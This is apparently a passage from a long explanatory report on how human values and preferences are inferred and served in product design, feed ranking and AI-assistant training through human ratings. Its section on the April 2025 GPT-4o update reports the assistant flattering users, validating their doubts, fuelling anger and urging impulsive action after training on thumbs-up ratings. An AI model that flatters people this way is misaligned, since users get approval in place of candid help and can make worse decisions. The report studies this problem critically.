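| Privacy first: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The local version has the highest average, although it is not the best under any single set of values. Today's customers would get a controller worth 6.8 to them instead of one worth 7.7, which a competitor may sell them. A simple average also weights all three futures equally. If the first two sets of values are equally likely and the manufacturer puts the chance of "privacy first" below about 19%, the cloud version has the higher expected score. No average accounts for a value that nobody thought to include, such as preventing damp.

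Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend these strategies particularly for value changes that come from outside the product. The strategies are less helpful if the controller itself has made the household fussier about temperature. An adaptable controller would then adjust to a standard it had helped to create, and the manufacturer would still have to decide whether it should do so.

### Techno-moral scenarios and the Collingridge dilemma

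A manufacturer can choose better sets of values if it has some idea of how values might change. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, makes this difficult. By the time people know a technology's effects, companies have invested in it and other products depend on it, so it is hard to change. At the design stage, for example, engineers may need a few weeks to stop a controller from sending motion data to the manufacturer. Once a million homes have the controller and insurers are buying the data, the same change could ruin a business.

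Techno-moral scenarios are meant to help people learn more while a technology is still easy to change. People who write them imagine how the technology and people's morals might alter each other, instead of judging future effects by present standards. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe three steps, which an invented scenario about rented homes can illustrate.

1. The authors sketch existing moral views. Most people think that a landlord should provide adequate heating, and that when tenants come and go is their own business.
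2. They introduce the technology and anticipate the controversies. Landlords want data from the controllers so that they can prevent frozen pipes. Tenants object that the same data shows when they are out. A charity points out that it could also identify older people living in dangerously cold rooms.
3. They consider how people might settle the argument, and what would then seem normal. Perhaps a new law lets landlords receive warnings about cold rooms but no information about movement. Ten years later, people regard a landlord who ignores a warning as negligent, although nobody in the first step thought that landlords had a duty to monitor temperatures.

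The manufacturer could respond by keeping temperature warnings separate from motion data from the start, which would be useful even if the law in the scenario never passed. But a plausible scenario may still be improbable, and other writers could have ended this one with tenants refusing all monitoring. Scenarios are therefore better for finding decisions that would be hard to reverse than for predicting what people will value.

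Designers can also try to get evidence sooner. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest testing prototypes on a small scale, using questionnaires and focus groups to detect changes in values, and continuing to monitor and redesign products after people have bought them. They mention ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in texts, including values the texts don't name. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a diagramming method for tracking changes in values and other parts of a project, from the first design to maintenance. But monitoring does not remove the dilemma, because designers still get the evidence after people have started to use the product.

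### Eighteen designers using generative AI

In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed 18 designers trying to work from a value. The designers had between 2 and 24 years of experience, and all had used generative AI in their work. Four had designed AI products professionally.

Each participant chose one value from a list of ten and had 20 minutes to sketch an AI product that would support designers three years in the future. They could use tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Midjourney, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers then interviewed them for 45 minutes. Participants did not have to identify stakeholders or weigh competing values, as they would in full value sensitive design.

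Sixteen of the 18 participants struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete ideas. Thirteen tended to accept the AI tool's suggestions too readily because the suggestions sounded technically expert and seemed to match their chosen value. One participant who wanted to support creativity "couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began". Participants were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like. One felt that a suggestion gave users the appearance of choice without real agency, but could not explain why.

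Efficiency was the most popular value. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think this is because the AI tools that participants routinely used favour efficiency. That is possible, but participants chose their values before the exercise began, and one explained the choice by citing tight deadlines and poor allocation of resources at work, so designers may have valued efficiency long before they had AI.

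Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that participants consistently struggled to foresee how values might change once a product was in use. They give the example of a product designed around ownership, which users might at first take to mean being able to customise the product, and later to mean being able to see and correct what the system does. One designer said they would have to imagine how today's value conflicts might change after people adopted the product. Another compared AI to the camera, which took portrait commissions from painters but led to photography as an art.

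The study gave participants only twenty minutes to imagine the future of a value and had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether the tools made foresight harder. But the sketches suggest that designers can overlook conflicts that already exist. One participant sketched a product meant to promote sustainability that would probably have needed continuous data collection and retraining, but did not address the computing this would require. Another product, meant to promote autonomy, had no visible way for users to override its decisions.

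### Evidence from finished products

Researchers have developed many methods for value sensitive design but have done little to test whether these methods change the resulting products. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) covers 14 methods and cites projects on subjects as varied as implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice. According to *About VSD*, a page by the developers of value sensitive design, product designers in industry have used its Security Cards, which help people think about threats to a system. This is evidence that people use the methods, but not that the methods change what they build.

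The best evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own work. UrbanSim's developers wanted the simulation to be fair to different forms of transport and to answer questions that mattered to residents, some of whom cared about walkable neighbourhoods. They therefore had to model walking, which required a finer map than modelling cars did. A value clearly affected the software, although the developers might have made the same decision without a formal method. The evidence from the cookie project is weaker. Friedman and colleagues call their modified browser a proof of concept, and they do not report how many people adopted it or whether it changed their decisions about cookies.

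In a stronger test, researchers would give several teams the same brief, train half of them in the method, and ask people who did not know which teams were trained to compare the finished products. The researchers would then have to return some years later to see whether the products still suited their users' values. Companies have little reason to pay for such a study.

They may also have little reason to use the methods. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that moral values can conflict with a company's economic aims, and hope that an alternative design will at least give critics a better argument. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues describe value sensitive design as contested and unevenly adopted, and note that designers often join AI projects after other people have decided what the projects are for. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* reports van de Poel's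 worry that competition over generative AI leaves companies hardly any time to think about values, let alone values that change. Some AI developers publish written specifications of how their models should behave, so outsiders can at least compare the models' behavior with the specifications.

Laws can change products even when producers do not share the values behind the laws. After the European Union banned battery cages, farmers had to house their hens differently whether or not they had come to care more about animal welfare.

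## Goals inferred from behaviour in recommender systems

Whereas value sensitive design begins with what people say matters to them, social media companies rely mostly on what people do. Their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or songs to show each person, predict how that person will react and rank the options accordingly. Some critics say that behaviour is a poor guide to people's goals, even if those goals never change. Others say that the feed changes the goals.

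### How software ranks a feed

When someone opens an app, the software collects posts it could show and predicts how likely the person is to like, share or reply to each one, and how long they will spend on it. Engineers train it to make these predictions on records of earlier behaviour. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

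score = Σ *w*ₖ × *a*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ is the predicted amount of action *k*, such as the probability of a reply or the expected minutes of watching, and *w*ₖ is the weight the company gives that action.

In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a minute of watching has a weight of 0.1. The last two columns show the scores when a reply has a weight of 1 and when it has a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score, reply = 1 | Score, reply = 10 |
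|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Science video | 10% | 1% | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The photo comes first and the insult last with the lower weight on replies, but the higher weight puts the insult first. If the company returns the weight on replies to 1 and raises the weight on a minute of watching to 0.5, the science video comes first with a score of 1.11. The predictions about the user are identical in all three cases, so the order changes only because the company changes how much each behaviour counts.

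Ranking by engagement treats clicks and replies as revealed preferences, as economists treat purchases. Edelman and colleagues object that revealed preferences mix people's values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, with no way to separate them.

### How developers talk about listeners

Developers have not always judged recommenders by engagement. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did, and a team won the prize in 2009. *Captivating Algorithms* (2019), by the anthropologist Nick Seaver, describes how measures of whether users stay came to matter more than this kind of accuracy. Seaver did fieldwork among makers of music recommenders in the United States, and the developers he met often described their purpose as "hooking" people. He compares their systems to animal traps, which hunters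 design around the habits of their prey.

The same developers also talked enthusiastically about taste. In *Computing Taste* (2022), Seaver describes people who loved music and wanted to help listeners cope with far more of it than anyone could hear. They distinguished keen listeners, who go looking for songs, from "lean-back" listeners, who want suitable music without much effort. A developer who thinks this way takes a listener's staying as a sign of having helped them, and so sees little conflict between serving people and keeping them. Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence of how developers picture their users, but it cannot show whether the listeners who stayed were glad they had.

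### Replies to posts people dislike

A reply is especially hard to interpret, because people reply to friends and also to strangers who annoy them. X's feed still gives replies particular weight, according to Stanford University (2026). *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values that an AI model detected in their posts and feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, while posts in the algorithmic "For You" feed tended to go against them.

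People's likes and reposts also matched their values, but they often replied to posts they disagreed with. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reports that this pattern was particularly noticeable among Democrats. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it.

The mismatch doesn't prove that people would rather not see these posts. A person who values tolerance may want to find intolerant posts to answer them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter (now X) users more directly about their reactions. Their audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that the platform's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional and hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

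### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps, so refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away. The paper's model shows how a company can make the same mistake with its feed, even if it wants only to benefit its users.

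Their user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability *q* that it wants another. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, an item grips it and the user goes straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items in a visit is

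1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the reflective self's expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items that followed. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and a company tries out different kinds of content.

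| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who measured only the length of visits would see the same improvement, from five items to eight, in the second and third rows. If the company kept making its content more moreish, visits would lengthen to ten items, and the user would get no net benefit. Any further increase would make the user quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

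Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content may also be better content. If each item in this example were worth 2 + 0.8*p* instead of 2, so that value rose with moreishness, the user would benefit most when *p* was 0.5, with visits of six items. Visits would be longest, at almost 14 items, when *p* was about 0.9 and the benefit had fallen to zero. More engagement is therefore a good sign up to a point, but the company cannot tell from the length of visits where that point is.

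Kleinberg and colleagues keep their basic model simple by leaving out other data that real companies have, such as how often people come back. They also assume from the start that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Edelman and colleagues argue that every correction of this kind depends on a judgement from outside the preferences themselves. For example, someone's reflective self might insist on an evening of foreign news that they would not be glad to have watched.

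### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested for this kind of conflict in about 2,000 American adults recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020, participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes (39%) a day less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which weakens when people use the apps less.

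Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits. The limits took effect the next day, and participants usually could not override them immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if their preferences never conflicted.

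From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because, in their economic model, today's overuse strengthens tomorrow's habit. The 48-minute estimate is less certain than the 22-minute effect because it depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. But the limits might have had a smaller effect if the surveys had not guided participants through setting them to match their ideal use.

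Individuals also differ widely from this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimated that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payments slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, mainly because people concentrated better, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. The participants were volunteers, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. In March 2026, Meta and Google lost *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, in which the plaintiff claimed that they had deliberately designed addictive platforms.

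Someone can overuse an app and still gain a great deal from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what users pay.

### Feedback loops

The payments also show how past use can affect later demand. This relates to the second complaint, that feeds change what people want. A recommender learns from choices among the items it has already shown, so its suggestions influence the data it uses to make the next ones.

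Inferring preferences from behaviour can mislead a company even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half of whatever a service offers. By chance, the service offers 60 jazz songs and 40 folk songs, so the listener plays 30 and 20. If the software counts plays without allowing for what it offered, it will infer that the listener prefers jazz and offer still more of it. After a year, the listener may actually have come to prefer jazz. The record of plays could look much the same either way, but only a real change in taste would be a preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants caused by using a system.

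Feedback loops can also involve the people who post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they learn from rankings which messages spread, and so gradually change what is available to everyone. Readers might then click on more outrage because their feeds contain more of it, even if they like it no better than before. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests such dynamics in controlled experiments and finds that rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together made audiences more polarised.

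### The 2022 proposal to penalise preference shifts

A company that optimises for long-term engagement has a further reason to worry about feedback loops, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Its software can increase engagement over time by moving people towards the easier ones. In 2022, companies including YouTube and Meta were working on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that can take such long-term effects into account.

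In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before it is released. They describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item as a matching list, *x*. The item's value to the user is *u*ₜ · *x*, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Because *u*ₜ cannot be observed, they train a model to infer it from what people saw and what they chose, assuming that choices follow a version of the logit formula used in conjoint analysis. They then use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a different recommender.

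To judge those changes, they compare the resulting preferences with two sets they consider relatively safe: the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random. They call the changes that happen under random recommendations "natural" shifts. During training, the recommender gets credit for items that score well by the user's current preferences and by both benchmarks.

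They tested the method on simulated users. The table compares a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with two that plan ahead.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

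The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and sharply raised the other two scores. Those scores were expected to rise because training rewarded them. The more useful finding is that the method also worked when the recommender was trained on the estimated model of users instead of the true one.

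Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated world so that manipulation would be rewarded, which made it a favourable test. They acknowledged that nobody had measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have. Their benchmarks are also debatable, because a year of random posts would influence a person too, and a system that stuck to someone's original preferences would penalise discovering jazz as readily as sliding into compulsively watching gambling videos.

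Carroll and Dragan later worked with Milli on the audit of Twitter's real feed, and Carroll went on to study reward functions that change in AI systems more generally. Meanwhile, several other groups ran experiments on real people's feeds.

### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. These users engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

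Three later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use X with the algorithmic feed either on or off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down. *Science* published that study in 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings, which promoted material such as constructive comments or reliable news. Degrees in the table are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

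| | X, 2023 | X, 2024 | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Length | About seven weeks | Ten days, the last seven with a changed feed | Up to six months |
| Feelings about political parties | No effect | Opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap between own and opposing party 1.5 degrees narrower |
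| Other feelings and opinions | More conservative when switched on, no effect when switched off | Less or more anger and sadness while browsing | No effect on well-being, empathy or support for political violence |
| Use | More engagement when switched on | No measurable effect | Small, mixed effects |

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for Meta's null results. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

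One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was switched off. If so, researchers who switch off a feed that people have used for years will miss much of its influence. However, people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and only about 1,200 started with the chronological one. Those who chose it may have differed from the others in some way that also made them easier to influence.

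A new political priority could be a change in goals, if someone comes to care more about crime, or a change in belief, if their feed convinces them that there is more crime. The accounts people followed are more direct evidence of what they wanted from the feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not, so the new preference persisted when the algorithm no longer chose the posts.

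The effects on feelings about parties are small but fairly consistent. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree effect to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Only two of their five rankings had a significant effect individually, and they examined ten main outcomes, so the result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing alongside the similar result from Piccardi and colleagues. Stray and colleagues could change only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones. An experiment on scattered individuals also cannot show how people would post if everyone's ranking changed.

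Under the new rankings, active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Making a feed less divisive therefore need not reduce use by much. Users reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A company might reject these rankings if it judged them by user satisfaction, but accept them if it judged them by their effect on political hostility.

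### Surveys and user controls

The simplest alternative to inferring what people want is to ask them. YouTube, for example, has asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and uses their answers to predict how others would rate what they watch. A survey can show that someone regretted watching a video they clicked on, but most people ignore surveys, so YouTube still has to infer most of the answers from behaviour.

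Other companies let people choose how their feeds work. X has a chronological tab, and Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds designed by other users. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Yet 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had started with X's algorithmic feed, the default. The heaviest users in YouGov's poll preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. They may use social media heavily because these feeds suit them, or they may have come to like the feeds through heavy use.

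On Threads, people can describe the changes they want to their feed in ordinary language. *Dear Algo* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 89 posts the system had accepted as relevant to a request and judged that 84 matched it exactly. The study also compares people's behaviour in the week before and the week after a request. But people choose when to make requests, perhaps when their interests are already changing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new feed.

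*Compass* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a feed based on people's reflections while they browse. In a field study with 15 participants, the system scored 84.1 out of 100 for usability, and the comparison system scored 83.2. This suggests that reflection need not make a feed tiresome to use, although a study this small could easily miss a difference.

### Ranking by stated values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) ranked people's own X feeds according to each person's values. They used a version of Schwartz's theory of values that has 19 values, including caring, achievement and novelty. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, and users decide how much weight to give each value. The software then scores and sorts the posts much as an engagement ranking does, but uses values instead of clicks.

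In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed people a value-ranked feed beside their usual one and asked which was which. People could tell them apart, though less easily when they had combined several values. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so value ranking greatly changed what came first. People may recognise a feed without preferring it, however, and the experiments did not test whether they would be happier with it after a month.

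*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found little sign that young adults who arranged their own news feeds asked only for views they already held, which is one worry about such feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did, but contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide.

A post that expresses a value may also do little to serve it. Someone who gives caring a high weight could see many posts about kindness and never learn that a friend is ill. Setting 19 weights also takes effort, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that software could learn them implicitly instead. If it learned them from clicks and replies, a user who often argued with strangers might end up with a high weight on the values those strangers express.

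## Goals learned from ratings in AI assistants

Companies that develop AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. A considered judgement should be a better guide to what someone wants than a click or an angry reply. But the company still decides whose judgements to collect and what to ask, and must turn the results into a number that software can maximise.

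### From comparisons to a reward function

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistants. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

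Human ratings are one source of these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use the choices to fit a reward function, which gives every answer a score *r*. They usually assume that choices follow the logit formula from market research, with only two options:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

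If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the formula puts A's score about 1 point above B's. If 88 of 100 prefer B to C, B is about 2 points above C. A is then about 3 points above C, so the formula predicts that 95 of 100 raters would choose A over C, even though nobody compared them. In practice, the reward function is a neural network, so it can also score answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

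A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward function and trains the assistant on the same kind of comparison between pairs of answers.

### One set of preferences for everyone

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer cheerful answers and 40 prefer blunt ones. The reward function will score cheerful answers about 0.4 points higher, and a model trained only to score well will be cheerful with everybody, including people who dislike cheerfulness. If tastes reverse a year later, the model will stay cheerful until the company collects new comparisons and retrains it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as optimising against a static snapshot of preferences while users and the world keep changing.

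Pooling the ratings also hides how much each rater cares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. A rater who finds an answer slightly worse than another can therefore have the same effect on the result as one who finds it deeply insulting.

The pool of raters may not resemble the users, either. Tomašev and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which models trained on ratings moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and were less likely to reflect those of older and religious people. In a 2025 study they also cite, the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the answers of the language models tested.

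A company could try to solve these problems by collecting new ratings from its actual users and letting the assistant remember each user. OpenAI tried something like this in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

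The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please people at the expense of helping them.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval is given a weight of 0.2 and added to the main signal, the candid answer scores higher, 8.8 to 6.8. If the weight is 0.8, the flattering answer scores higher, 12.2 to 11.2. The user is the same in both cases, as with the ranking of a feed.

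Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial users' approval was probably sincere, so OpenAI needed another standard to conclude that the model was worse. It had one in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI added that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

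OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so its account does not show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up ratings. The episode is still good evidence that training on immediate approval can contribute to a model that serves people badly. But the update was in use for only a few days, so it provides little evidence about whether such a model changes what people want.

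### What 94 research papers mean by values

Researchers call trying to make AI systems act in accordance with human values "value alignment". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what people in this field take values to be in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94.

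Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. For most questions, they chose between two positions, such as static or dynamic values, or marked unclear cases "not applicable". The last column of the table shows how often annotators gave the same answer.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values AI should follow | 91% | 80.1% |
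| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Describes values thinly, without their social context | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

Only 29 papers reported how many people rated the answers, and the number was usually below 100. Smart and colleagues also found researchers replacing human raters with language models, because people were expensive, slow or inconsistent. They quote the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, who were unusual in acknowledging that their procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader idea of human values.

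The results on preferences and measurement are fairly solid, but the result on static values is not. Annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, and the rubric counted a paper as static if it did not explain how values change, so papers that never discussed change were grouped with papers that denied it. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%.

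The sample also favours their conclusion, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to use human feedback, which involves maximising a reward. And a technical paper may not need a theory of values. One group in the sample argued that researchers could keep a very capable model from catastrophic behaviour without first settling what human values are. That is reasonable for catastrophes, but it doesn't much help a developer decide whether an assistant should flatter someone.

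### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target even if companies measure them well, partly because preferences can change without people having learned anything. Suppose a student asks an assistant for comments on her essays, and a year later asks it to write them. She may have found that comments never helped her, in which case the assistant could try to serve the preferences she would have if fully informed. But a year of easier drafting may instead have made her less willing to write. Her new preference would then be no better informed than her old one, and an instruction to satisfy her preferences would not settle which one the assistant should satisfy.

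Preferences also depend on other people. The student may want a finished essay because her friends all submit AI-written ones, and she may wish that none of them did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that oppressive norms shape preferences, so an assistant that satisfies a preference may reinforce a norm that harms the person.

They therefore propose aligning an AI system with the norms appropriate to its social role. For example, a speechwriter is expected to write a client's speech, but a tutor should not write a pupil's essay. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, because people are willing to trade comfort against time or quality against cost.

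They suggest modeling a general assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant, who admits to being unsure what someone wants and does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard personal choice. A good assistant puts a person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

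On their account, RLHF already works partly in this way, although researchers describe it as learning preferences. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who dislikes poetry can still judge which of two sonnets better fits a request, so the choice reflects a standard for good answers more than what the rater wants. A company could therefore adopt much of the proposal by changing its instructions to raters while keeping the same training method.

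The proposal is most convincing where a role already exists. People have had centuries to work out what they expect of tutors, but only a few years for software that acts as tutor, speechwriter and confidant. Norms for this role are still forming, partly as people use the software. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide on them collectively, and favour agreements that everyone affected could accept over adding up preferences. Their approach improves on asking only what users prefer, but norms can become outdated just as preferences can.

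### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of preferences to guide AI and institutions, and also criticises writing values down as plain text. If a company instructs its assistant to "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the assistant could supply them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three responses fit the instruction, and a company that adds more instructions cannot easily predict how they will interact.

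One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which specify what kinds of things can count as values and how values relate to one another, but let people decide which values to hold. A thick model could, for instance, exclude slogans and things people want only as a means to something else. It could also record why someone holds a value, so that software could distinguish a change that corrects an oversight from one caused by pressure or habit.

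Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues created a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection said they would look for ways for the girl to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

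Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. Software combines these judgements into a graph and identifies the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but it concerns the fairness of the process, and the method does not include training an assistant on the results. The interviewer could also have steered people towards gentler answers, since it can be hard to tell from a transcript whether someone already held a value or was talked into it.

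Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, have few implementations and require several disciplines to work together. They also list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is helping people think about their values or subtly manipulating them.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI describe users

Companies currently rely on written documents to describe how their AI assistants should behave. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It is the company's final authority on Claude's behaviour and is crucial to training. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose. Both companies distinguish what a user asks for from what would be good for the user, but they emphasise different things.

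| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
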